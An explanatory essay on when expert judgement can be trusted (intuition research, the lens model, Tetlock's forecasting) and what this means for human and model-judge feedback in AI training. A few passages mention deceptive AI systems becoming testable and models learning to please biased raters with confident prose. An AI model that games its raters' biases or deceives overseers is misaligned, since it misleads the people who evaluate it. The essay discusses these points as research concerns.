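# When expert judgement of arguments can be trusted, and what this means for comparing human and machine feedback

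## What is a low-validity domain?

A low-validity domain is a field in which the cues available to a judge carry little information about the right answer, or in which judges never learn which cues are informative. Stock-picking, forecasting politics decades ahead and much of philosophy are often suggested as examples. The idea comes from psychology. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein used "validity" for the causal and statistical structure of a professional's working environment, and argued that intuition deserves trust only where that structure is regular and the professional has had a chance to learn it. The issue now arises in artificial intelligence because developers use people's judgements to test and train AI systems, including on questions whose answers nobody can look up.

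Fields differ in how a judge finds out whether a judgement was right. A chess player who sacrifices a knight knows the result of the game within hours. One win is weak evidence that the move was good, since an opponent can fail to punish a bad one, but the results of hundreds of games give the player a meaningful rating. A weather forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 70 per cent sees the next day whether it rained, and after enough such forecasts can check whether it rained about seven times in ten. Kahneman and Klein cite evidence that forecasters' skill still varies by task, and is better for routine temperature and rainfall than for hail. A mathematician with a new proof can ask colleagues to check it line by line, or have a computer program do so.

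A philosopher who argues that people have free will gets feedback only through replies from other philosophers. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers asked 1,785 English-speaking philosophers 100 questions, including one on free will. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 59 per cent accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, the view that free will can exist even if earlier causes fix every event. Another 19 per cent favoured libertarianism, the view that free will exists and requires that earlier causes do not fix everything, and 11 per cent thought there is no free will. These views exclude one another, so whichever of them is true, at least about three in ten respondents hold a mistaken one. In PhilPapers' comparison with its 2009 survey, no answer on free will moved by as much as four percentage points.

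### Validity and reliability

The validity of a judgement is how closely it tracks the truth or quality the judge is trying to assess. Its reliability is how far repeated judgements agree with one another, whether or not they are right. Researchers call this inter-rater agreement when different judges assess the same items. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, follow the social sciences in linking validity to systematic error, which pushes results the same way every time, and reliability to random error, which scatters them. Each kind of error reduces the quality it is linked to.

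A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high shows 75 kilos every time a 70-kilo man steps on it. Its readings are perfectly reliable but wrong. A second scale from the same faulty batch would show the same number, so comparing the two wouldn't reveal the fault. To discover it, he needs ground truth, which is an answer that somebody has established independently of the judgements under test, such as a weight he already knows.

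A scale that is always off by five kilos has only a mild bias, because it still ranks people correctly by weight. Similarly, a marker who gives every essay ten points too many still puts the better essay first. A bias that varies with the item is more worrying, because it can change the ranking. For example, a reader who gives extra credit for fluent prose will consistently put a fluent bad argument above a clumsy good one.

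Agreement still matters because unreliability limits validity. In the textbook model, a score X is a true value T plus a random error E that is uncorrelated with T, so Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(E). Reliability is Var(T)/Var(X), and the correlation between single scores and true values is its square root. If repeated scores correlate at 0.49, a single score can't correlate with the truth at more than 0.7. The actual correlation may be much lower, because the model's "true value" T includes any bias the judges share.

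Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment that shows how much inconsistency can reduce the accuracy of expert judgement. In 1970 Goldberg gave 29 clinicians the personality-test profiles of psychiatric patients and asked which patients were psychotic and which neurotic. He then built a statistical model of each clinician by estimating how much weight that person gave to each of the test's 11 scales. On new cases the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. Their only advantage was consistency, since each model applied its clinician's own weights in the same way to every case.

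Logicians use "valid" in a different sense, calling a deduction valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) includes an example that shows the difference between the two senses. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true; so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The deduction is logically valid, but the argument is meant to derive an "ought" from purely factual premises, and it fails because the premise that all her beliefs are true already assumes that her moral beliefs are true. A reader who saw that the logic was valid and concluded that the argument had closed the gap between "is" and "ought" would have judged it poorly.

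### Three ways to check a verdict

The simplest way to check a judgement is to wait and see what happens, which psychologists call outcome feedback. This works only if the outcome arrives in time to be useful. Prompt outcomes make a domain's validity measurable, but not necessarily high. A share trader learns every day how his picks have done, yet Kahneman and Klein see little reason to trust his intuition, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it. They have more trust in an experienced nurse's sense that an infant is falling ill, since there are very probably early signs of infection that she can learn.

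Formal methods can show that an argument is correct without waiting for events. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He released the proof as some 17 million lines of code in the proof-checking language Lean. There was no human-readable paper, and *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens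 of people had compiled the code and several independently written programs had checked the proof. Mathematicians could therefore know that the proof was correct before any of them had understood it.

People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, as Kevin Buzzard explains in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, though it would reject any purported proof of it. Buzzard also looked at the AI-generated theorems that OpenAI published in October 2026. Of the 290 that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem (OpenAI had never claimed that it did). An expert can usually spot a mismatch quickly, but a current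 formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, rests on more than 10,000 lines of definitions.

That leaves peer criticism, meaning objections from other competent people that the judge has to answer. A critic can point out an ambiguous premise or a case that the judge forgot. But a critic has no access to the answer either, and may have the same blind spots. Nineteenth-century physicists were free to criticise one another, yet they widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the luminiferous aether. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) say that the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 forced physicists to give up this idea. More generally, they think that scientists' individual judgement has often been bad and that repeated testing has corrected it,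 more effectively in physics than in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

### Sorting research by how people evaluate it

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), an essay on whether AI systems could take over the work of making AI safe, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how it can be evaluated. In the easiest domains, which he calls "number go up", evaluators ask whether a precise metric improved, such as a score for how well a model predicts text from the internet. In what he calls normal science, they ask less precise questions, such as whether an experiment was well run and whether the hypothesis fits the rest of the data, but they can keep checking their answers against experiments. Carlsmith includes mathematics here too, because its methods of evaluation are strong and well established. In conceptual research, evaluators can't rely mainly on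 experiments or formal methods, so they have to think about the work and argue over it. His main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate.

Whether research is conceptual in this sense depends on how people evaluate it, not on the kind of thinking that produced it. Einstein's work on relativity was a huge conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. Timing also matters. A forecast about 2060 has a true answer, but nobody can consult it when deciding whether to believe the forecast. Work can also change category, as when some speculation about deceptive AI systems became testable once capable enough systems existed.

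A task can be hard to check without having low validity. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria of success, from fuzzy ones, which lack them, and note that people do some fuzzy tasks very well. For example, almost everyone can recognise a bus in a photograph, though hardly anyone could write down the rule for doing so. The trader, by contrast, has a clear criterion but no useful cues. Nobody can measure validity in philosophy directly, so the case that it is low has to be indirect. Carlsmith's case rests on the track record of conceptual fields, where disagreement is widespread, persistent and hard to resolve, much more so than in the empirical sciences. That seems right, but disagreement only proves that many people are wrong, and some of them may still be good judges.

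### Judging an argument and judging a conclusion

Cooper and colleagues (2025) define a conceptual question, roughly, as one that has no realistically accessible ground truth and no widely accepted method for resolving it, but on which people can still make progress by considering and debating arguments. The requirement that progress be possible excludes questions that are simply unknowable, such as how many hairs Julius Caesar had on his head when he died. They listed the Riemann hypothesis as non-conceptual when it was still unproved, because mathematicians already agreed on what would settle it. Many subjects mix both kinds of question. Whether a set of axioms for a voting system is consistent can be settled by proof, but whether those axioms capture what people mean by fairness is a conceptual question, related to Buzzard's worry about formal statements but harder. *Introducing the Conceptual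 Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) gives a more practical description, covering questions where evidence is limited, nobody can feasibly verify the answer, and one has to rely heavily on argument.

They propose asking judges to assess single arguments instead of answering the disputed question. They think this is easier, especially when the judge sees an argument next to the position it attacks, and sometimes easier still when the judge rates one aspect at a time.

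Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most total well-being. Bob might object that consequences can't be all that matters, and cite trolley problems, in which most people's moral reactions depend on more than the number of lives saved. Or he might object that the theory breaks down when the amounts of well-being are infinite. Nobody knows how to establish whether utilitarianism is true, but much about the quality of Bob's objections seems clear. Both are sensible if Alice has not dealt with them. If she has restricted her theory to finite cases, the infinity objection is nearly irrelevant, and if she has already addressed the theory's counterintuitive verdicts, merely citing trolley problems is much less persuasive. The trolley objection challenges a more central part of the theory, but the infinity objection is easier to make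 rigorous because it relies less on intuition.

Cooper and colleagues admit they have little theoretical justification for the thesis. They appeal instead to the practice of philosophy, where few large debates have ever ended but both sides often acknowledge the same arguments as important, and where textbooks mostly teach arguments. Carlsmith likewise thinks philosophers agree more about what counts as good work than about the answers, although he finds even the remaining disagreement worrying. This is decent evidence that verdicts on arguments are more reliable than verdicts on conclusions. It is weaker evidence that they are valid, since people with the same training may share the same biases. A judge could also rate every objection to utilitarianism correctly and still combine them badly when reaching a conclusion, for instance by counting two objections separately when they rest on the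 same intuition.

### Why the quality of human verdicts matters for AI

Developers first train a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to continue text. In training on human feedback, people then compare pairs of the model's answers and mark the better one, and the developers adjust the model to give more answers of the sort people preferred, often using a second model trained to predict those preferences. Developers also use such ratings to measure how good a finished model is. In machine feedback, the ratings come instead from a model judge, a language model instructed to rate or compare texts, usually because it is cheaper and faster. Researchers have mostly defended model judges by showing that their scores correlate with human ones, but Chehbouni and colleagues object that the human judgements may not be valid. If raters are too easily swayed by confident prose, a model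 trained on their choices will learn to write it, and a model judge with the same bias will look accurate because its ratings agree with theirs. Bowkis and colleagues make the general point that human approval does not indicate correctness where human judgement is systematically flawed.

Machine feedback can also make a model's judgements more consistent without making them more accurate, even when no human rater is involved. At Google DeepMind, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, had a small language model write arguments about moral dilemmas from classic novels, compare its own arguments in pairs, and train on its own preferences. Afterwards its moral verdicts were steadier. On ambiguous dilemmas, reversing the order of the options changed its answer in 6.6 per cent of cases, down from 14.3. But its accuracy at matching fables to their morals, a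 test with agreed right answers, fell from 56.5 to 53.4 per cent. When people described a personal conflict, it sided with whichever party was narrating about as often as before.

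## When does experience produce reliable judgement?

Gary Klein had studied firefighters and admired their intuition. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgement, including his own. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, yet he went on feeling sure. The two men expected to disagree about when to trust a professional's intuition, but found that they mostly agreed.

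### Intuition as recognition

In the 1980s Klein and his colleagues studied how fire commanders decide what to do when they have no time to compare options. They expected commanders to weigh two plans, but most considered only one. A commander would recognise the kind of fire, think of an action that suited it, and imagine carrying it out. If he foresaw a problem he changed the plan, and he thought of another only if he couldn't fix the first. Chess masters seem to work in a similar way. Chase and Simon estimated that a master can recognise between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns of pieces, so good moves come to mind without much searching.

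Kahneman and Klein accept Herbert Simon's view that intuition is simply recognition. Something in the situation reminds the expert of information stored in memory, and that information contains the answer. The same process lets anyone hear that a friend on the phone is tired.

People can recognise a pattern without being able to describe it. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that some infants were developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about specific past cases and worked out which signs they had noticed. Some of these signs were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and wrote a course for new nurses. Kahneman and Klein don't report how often the nurses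 raised false alarms, so the case is better evidence that useful signs existed than that the nurses were highly accurate.

### The two conditions

Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for trusting an intuition follow from the view that intuition is recognition. The environment must contain cues that are reliably related to what happens next, and the expert must have learned to recognise those cues, which takes long practice with quick and clear feedback.

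An environment can meet the first condition and still involve a lot of luck. A good poker player loses many hands but reliably finds better bets than a weak one. Kahneman and Klein think share prices and long-range politics fail the first condition, and they cite Philip Tetlock's finding that experts forecast distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers did. A fire commander's situation can meet the first condition but fail the second. A burning skyscraper that has unexpectedly lost the heat shielding around its supports still obeys the laws of physics, but he has never seen a fire like it.

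Their reasoning about politics may be circular. They infer that politics is unpredictable from the experts' consistent failure, then use that unpredictability to explain the failure. For shares they have an independent argument, that prices already reflect public information. For politics they offer only a thought experiment, in which the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would surely have gone very differently, but nobody can say how.

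Feedback can also mislead. Robin Hogarth calls an environment "wicked" if experience in it tends to teach people the wrong lesson. One of his examples is an early twentieth-century physician who often predicted which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. His predictions kept coming true, so he learned to trust them. As far as he could tell, he had plenty of practice and clear results, but those results depended on his own predictions.

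### Confidence and the limits of expertise

Experts can't reliably tell from the inside whether an intuition comes from recognition or from a mental shortcut. Kahneman and Klein give the example of Julie, who could read fluently at four and is now about to graduate. When asked to guess her grade point average, most people immediately think of one as impressive as her early reading. Without noticing, they have answered an easier question about how precocious she was. Early reading is only weakly related to later grades, so they should have guessed something much closer to the average student's.

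People's confidence often depends much more on how well their information fits together than on how good it is. Five weak reports that repeat one another can therefore make someone more confident than one strong report. Larrick and Feiler (2015) note in *Expertise in Decision Making* that people who say they are 90 per cent confident in a prediction are typically right about 70 per cent of the time.

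Experts are especially likely to be overconfident when they move from a task they have mastered to a similar-looking one they haven't. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise", and they think it is the rule. An auditor may be good at checking what customers owe a firm but much worse at spotting fraud. A financial analyst may know that a company will sell a lot of its product but have no idea whether its shares are underpriced. Such people often get plenty of feedback on short-term questions and hardly any on long-term ones, so they carry their confidence from the first kind over to the second. The experts Klein studied seemed less prone to this. Engineers and weather forecasters, for example, usually refuse to give opinions outside their own area. The chapter *Expertise of Court Judges* (2010) similarly argues that competence should be assessed one task at a time.

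### Which professions develop expertise?

Psychologists in the 1980s disagreed about whether experts were impressive or barely better than amateurs. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that the two camps had studied different jobs. Decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had studied fields whose subject matter is stable, such as physics. He sorted professions by how well their experienced members performed, and looked for features of the work that distinguished the professions that did well from those that did poorly.

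| | Experts perform well | Experts perform poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Professions | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Subject matter | Things, mostly static | Human behaviour, which changes |
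| Problems | Fairly predictable, repetitive, easy to break into parts | Less predictable, often unique, hard to break into parts |
| Feedback | Available | Unavailable |
| Methods | Objective analysis, common decision aids | Subjective analysis only, few decision aids |

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they did some of their tasks well and others badly. The lists fit Kahneman and Klein's two conditions, but they don't establish which feature matters most, because they cover only 21 professions and the favourable features tend to occur together. Grain inspectors, for example, judge something that doesn't change, and they see a great deal of it.

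### People against formulas

Paul Meehl found in 1954 that experienced people often predicted outcomes no more accurately than a simple calculation. He reviewed about 20 studies that compared the predictions of human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of statistical formulas, on outcomes such as academic success or reoffending. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

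Later reviews support Meehl, though less strongly. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) examined studies of human health and behaviour and found formulas about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Kahneman and Klein report that, of the 136 studies, formulas did better in 63, clinicians did better in 8, and 65 showed no difference. Formulas therefore rarely did worse than clinicians, but they did better in slightly under half of the studies. A more recent preregistered meta-analysis, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, pooled 31 studies with 45,673 judgements of the risk that someone would commit an offence. It also found that formal tools predicted offending significantly better than unstructured judgement.

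Kahneman and Klein point out that the formulas were often wrong too, and that no study found clinicians missing a strong cue that the formula had detected, so the comparison doesn't show that the clinicians were incompetent. People usually find strong cues if they have enough practice and quick feedback. Formulas do better when the cues are weak, because statistical analysis is better at detecting them and a formula applies them the same way every time.

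Meehl's result also has limits. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, says that it requires a small set of possible outcomes, machine-readable data, and predictions evaluated only on average. These conditions favour formulas. If only the average error over thousands of parole decisions counts, it is hard to do better than to look up how often similar prisoners reoffended.

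### The lens model

A judge can go wrong by giving the cues the wrong weight or by using them inconsistently, and sometimes the cues themselves contain too little information. Psychologists separate these problems with the lens model, which they owe to Egon Brunswik. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, illustrate it with physicians who looked at biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease and estimated how long each would live. Researchers can fit two formulas to the features of the slides, one that predicts how long the patients actually lived and one that predicts what the physician said. Each formula is linear, meaning that it multiplies every feature by a weight and adds up the results. The lens model equation then breaks down the physician's accuracy:

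rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

- rₐ, or achievement, is the correlation between the judgements and the truth. It measures the validity of the judgements.
- G, or matching, is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is high if the judge gives the cues roughly the right relative weights.
- Rₑ is the predictability of the environment, meaning how well the best linear formula can predict the truth from the cues.
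- Rₛ is the judge's consistency, meaning how well a linear formula can predict the judge.
- C is the correlation between the parts of the truth and of the judgements that the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge has noticed something real that the formulas miss, such as a cue that nobody recorded or a meaningful combination of cues.

Suppose that a judge weights the cues nearly correctly (G = 0.9) in a moderately predictable environment (Rₑ = 0.6), but is somewhat inconsistent (Rₛ = 0.7). If C is zero, her achievement is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.38. If she applied the same weights with perfect consistency, it would be 0.9 × 0.6 × 1, or 0.54. If her weights were also perfect, it would rise only to 0.6, the most that any linear combination of the cues can achieve.

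Replacing a judge with her own formula, which psychologists call bootstrapping, can therefore sometimes improve on her judgements. The formula loses whatever she knew that a linear rule can't express, so bootstrapping helps only if C is small. In this example, C would have to be above about 0.28 for the judge to beat her formula. Rₛ is also an imperfect measure of consistency, since someone who followed a nonlinear rule perfectly would still have an Rₛ below 1.

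*Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) gives values for these terms from an experiment on psychiatric diagnosis in which clinicians judged 861 test profiles. For the typical clinician, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08, giving an achievement of about 0.28. The typical clinician's formula scored 0.31, and 86 per cent of the clinicians were less accurate than their own formula. When Goldberg built each formula from only a tenth of the profiles and tested it on the rest, the formula was still more accurate in 72 per cent of comparisons. This is more surprising because the clinicians believed that the diagnosis depended on complex patterns among the test scales, which a linear formula would miss.

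But consistency raised the typical clinician only from 0.28 to 0.31, while the best linear formula reached 0.46. Most of the avoidable error came from clinicians giving the test's scales the wrong weights. A formula built from a clinician's judgements has the same wrong weights, so it makes the same mistakes more consistently.

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, found a similar pattern across 259 sets of judgements from 78 papers. On average, matching was 0.81, predictability 0.79, consistency 0.80 and C only 0.05. Achievement averaged 0.55, compared with an estimated 0.64 for formulas modelling the judges. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 environments from 86 papers and also describes achievement as fairly high.

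These averages may overstate how well professionals judge. About four-fifths of the 259 environments were laboratory tasks, and many of them trained people during the task. Where people could not learn during the study, achievement averaged 0.44. Kaufmann and colleagues excluded studies with feedback because managers seldom hear whether they were right and physicians often never see the patient again. After they corrected for measurement error and other flaws in the studies, formulas had a larger advantage over judges than in the uncorrected figures.

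### Is feedback enough?

Some of Karelaia and Hogarth's results fit poorly with Kahneman and Klein's account. People's achievement did rise with practice, by 0.18 over an average of 103 trials, but Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that telling people the outcomes made them improve more. Information about the task itself, such as how strongly each cue was related to the outcome, did help. Experts also achieved no more than novices once the analysis allowed for differences between their tasks, though they were more consistent.

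One explanation is that a single outcome is weak evidence about which cue deserved more weight. If a patient with four worrying signs recovers, a doctor can't tell which sign she overrated, or whether the patient was just lucky. It may take thousands of cases to find out, and 103 trials is very little next to the thousands of hours that Larrick and Feiler think real expertise requires. So these results don't refute the second condition, but they suggest that people learn slowly from noisy outcomes, and faster if somebody else has already worked out the cues, as with the course for neonatal nurses.

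On the first condition, the studies overall found that people matched the cues about as well, and were about as consistent, in noisy environments as in predictable ones. They were less accurate in noisy environments because the cues contained less information, not because they used the cues less skilfully. But in the 45 field studies with the relevant data, consistency rose with predictability (correlation 0.52). That fits Kahneman and Klein's account better, and field studies are closer to the professional settings they had in mind.

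### From outcomes to arguments

All these studies compare judgements with outcomes that were later observed. Karelaia and Hogarth had to exclude studies without such outcomes, which are needed to calculate G, Rₑ and achievement. These numbers cannot be calculated for a philosopher's verdicts on free will for the same reason. Whether the framework applies to judgements of arguments depends on how similar they are to judgements that can be compared with observed outcomes.

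An obvious difference is that people weigh arguments more deliberately. The philosopher Peter Singer argued that if you ought to save a child drowning in a shallow pond, you also ought to give money to prevent deaths from famine abroad. A careful reader will check whether the conclusion follows from the premises and look for differences between the two cases, such as distance or the number of other people who could help. She can write down these steps and ask someone else to check them. But she also has to decide whether distance matters morally. She will probably rely on intuition for this, and her verdict may depend mostly on that intuition.

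A task can fit the framework even if some of its steps are deliberate. The fire commander also combined recognition with deliberate checking when he imagined carrying out his plan. Deliberate steps can even provide a kind of feedback that doesn't depend on outcomes. Kahneman and Klein mention a puzzle in which people look for a word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few people find the answer, but everyone who hears "sky" can see that it is right. Counterexamples in philosophy are often like this, in that they may take years to think of but only a minute to understand. For example, many philosophers used to define knowledge as justified true belief. Someone who happens to read the correct time from a stopped clock has a justified true belief about the time, but most people would say that he doesn't know it.

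Arguments also have several of the features that Shanteau associated with good performance. A written argument doesn't change while the reader examines it. The same mistakes recur, such as using a word in two senses or assuming the conclusion. Many arguments can be broken into parts, and the proposal by Cooper and colleagues that judges should rate one aspect at a time makes use of this. But judges get no feedback about whether the conclusion is true, and objective methods rarely cover more than the logic.

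This suggests that philosophers have fractionated expertise. If so, they should be better at noticing that an argument begs the question than at deciding how much six good objections together count against a theory. The research on clinicians and firefighters doesn't test this prediction, but it is a more useful starting point than asking whether philosophers are experts in general.

### Consistency without known answers

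Some researchers on expertise think we can identify experts without knowing how their judgements turned out. *Context Matters in Expert Performance* describes one such account, by Weiss and Shanteau (2014), in which an expert treats similar cases alike and different cases differently. We can apply this standard even where there is no definitive test of who is right, as with some medical diagnoses, and bad luck doesn't count against the expert.

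The same test would work for arguments. A researcher could show a philosopher the same argument twice, months apart and in different words, and see whether her verdict changes. The researcher could then add a serious flaw to the argument and see whether her verdict changes as it should. There would be little reason to trust the judgement of someone who failed both tests.

Passing these tests would prove much less. Larrick and Feiler point out that an astrologer can reason consistently about the stars although his predictions have nothing to do with reality. In lens model terms, repeated judgements provide evidence about Rₛ but not about Rₑ. Adding a flaw is a better test because the experimenter knows that it makes the argument worse, but it only covers flaws that people already know how to recognise.

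Researchers in Klein's tradition often identify experts by asking their colleagues. For example, firefighters identify an expert when they say that a fire would have spread less under a different captain. But Kahneman and Klein require evidence that the consensus reflects objectively successful performance. Firefighters can see how much of the building burned down, whereas philosophers who agree that a colleague is brilliant have no comparable way to check whether her conclusions are right.

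Bootstrapping may be more promising, because Goldberg intended it for situations in which nobody knows the right answers. A philosopher could rate many arguments for clarity, relevance and the plausibility of their premises, and also give each an overall score. A formula fitted to her scores would apply her standards more consistently than she does. But Goldberg quotes a warning from Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception about the evidence, a formula based on their judgements will reproduce it. The merits of an argument also don't simply add up, as they would in a linear formula, because one false premise can ruin a deduction however clear the rest of it is. Goldberg's clinicians believed something similar about personality tests and were largely wrong, but a deduction with a false premise is unsound as a matter of logic. A formula for rating arguments would therefore have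 to let a single fatal flaw outweigh everything else.

### Which condition fails?

Whether judgement in a low-validity field can be improved depends on which of the two conditions the field fails. If the cues contain no information, neither training nor consistency will help. If the cues are informative but people never get feedback, they could learn from test cases with known answers.

Widespread disagreement among philosophers is compatible with both explanations. The second seems more likely for many individual arguments, because features of arguments do carry some information. For example, an argument that rests on a contradiction or a factual mistake gives no good reason to believe its conclusion. Empirical work has also answered a few questions that philosophers once debated, such as whether physical space must follow Euclid's geometry, but the answers came far too late for most of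 the people who had debated them to learn anything. For some other questions, there may be nothing to learn. If our moral intuitions evolved independently of moral truth, for example, consulting them more carefully wouldn't bring anyone closer to it.

Philosophy may also be somewhat wicked in Hogarth's sense. Students learn which arguments are good from their teachers' marks, and later from referees and hiring committees. A student whose intuitions differ sharply from her teachers' may do badly and leave. If the remaining philosophers then cite their shared intuitions as evidence, they resemble the physician with the unwashed hands, because the profession's way of selecting people helped produce the agreement. The effect is probably weaker than in his case, since philosophers also reward original arguments against the majority view.

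A laboratory head choosing a research strategy is in a position closer to the financial analyst's. She learns within weeks whether an experiment worked, and after twenty years she may be very good at predicting which experiments will work. She learns much less about whether she chose the right research programme, because she makes only a few such choices in a career and rarely finds out what would have happened if she had chosen differently. Her choice also affects the result. If she gives her favourite project the best students and most of the money, it may succeed for that reason, and she'll conclude that she has good judgement.

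Both conditions probably fail here to some extent. Some breakthroughs depend on discoveries that nobody, however experienced, could have foreseen. But some failures have warning signs, such as a method that works only on toy problems, and people could learn to recognise these signs if they tracked enough past projects. Someone choosing between approaches to AI safety for systems that don't yet exist has even less to go on, since she can't know how closely past projects resemble the ones that will matter. Her experience gives her good reason to trust her judgement about whether next month's experiment will work, but much less reason to trust it about which approach will matter in ten years.

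## How good are expert forecasts when the answer arrives years later?

Long-range forecasts can be scored if somebody writes them down and waits. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did this for almost twenty years. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he asked 284 experts to predict, for example, whether multi-ethnic states would stay stable, how emerging markets would grow and whether countries would go to war. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) reports that they made about 29,000 predictions.

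Tetlock typically gave experts three possible outcomes and asked them to rate how likely each was on a scale from 0 to 10. Collins's *Expert Political judgment* gives the example of a country's economic growth, which might be below 1.75 per cent, above 3.25 per cent or in between. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* reports that the average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing, and slightly less accurate than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. More sophisticated statistical models beat the experts by a wide margin, as Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*.

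The difference between better and worse forecasters had more to do with how they thought than with how much they knew. Tetlock divided experts into hedgehogs and foxes, labels he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing, such as a theory of how markets work, and apply it everywhere. Foxes know many small things, distrust grand theories and change their minds more readily. Foxes were more accurate. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-term forecasts within their own speciality, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*, and experts with the biggest media profiles tended to be less accurate than their less famous colleagues.

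Tetlock couldn't assign people to be foxes, so the comparison doesn't show that a hedgehog would improve by imitating one. But it fits the earlier point that people's confidence depends on how coherent their information is. A specialist with a single theory can fit a lot of knowledge into it, so her story gets better as she learns more. This is a problem for anyone who judges experts by their arguments, because the hedgehog's argument is often tidier.

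### The Brier score

Most forecasting researchers measure accuracy with the Brier score. It squares the gap between the probability that a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Suppose she gives a 70 per cent chance of rain:

- If it rains, she scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09.
- If it stays dry, she scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.

Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. (Brier's original version adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, which doubles all these numbers for a yes-or-no question.)

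The score rewards honesty. If an event has probability p and the forecaster says q, her expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

She can't control the first term on the right. The second is zero only if she says exactly p, so she can't gain on average by exaggerating or hedging.

A good forecaster needs both calibration and discrimination. She is well calibrated if her probabilities match how often the events happen. She discriminates well if she gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who says "30 per cent" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. Tetlock's foxes did better than his hedgehogs on both measures.

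### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers then looked for ways to make forecasters better. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, ran a tournament in which five teams and a control group gave probabilities on hundreds of questions. One was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea in 2013 would kill at least one person. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, most questions were about events between a month and a year away, and the organisers chose questions where a reasonable answer would be between 10 and 90 per cent. Tetlock and Mellers's team, the Good Judgment Project, won the tournament.

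Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or none, and to work alone or in teams (*Psychological strategies for winning a geopolitical forecasting tournament*, 2014). The training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates and to watch for common biases. Team members shared information online and discussed their reasons. Both training and teamwork made forecasts more accurate. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner say that the training took about an hour and improved accuracy by roughly 10 per cent, and that teams were 23 per cent more accurate than individuals.

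The third method was tracking, in which the researchers took the top 2 per cent of forecasters after the first year, called them superforecasters and put them together in elite teams. If these people had merely been lucky, their scores should have fallen back towards the average in the second year. Mellers and colleagues report in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters* (2015) that the superforecasters stayed highly accurate two years in a row. Tetlock and Gardner put the correlation between an individual's results in successive years at about 0.65, and say that about 70 per cent of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. This is strong evidence of skill, but the elite teams make it harder to interpret, because members were not assigned at random and some of their later success must have come from having such good colleagues.

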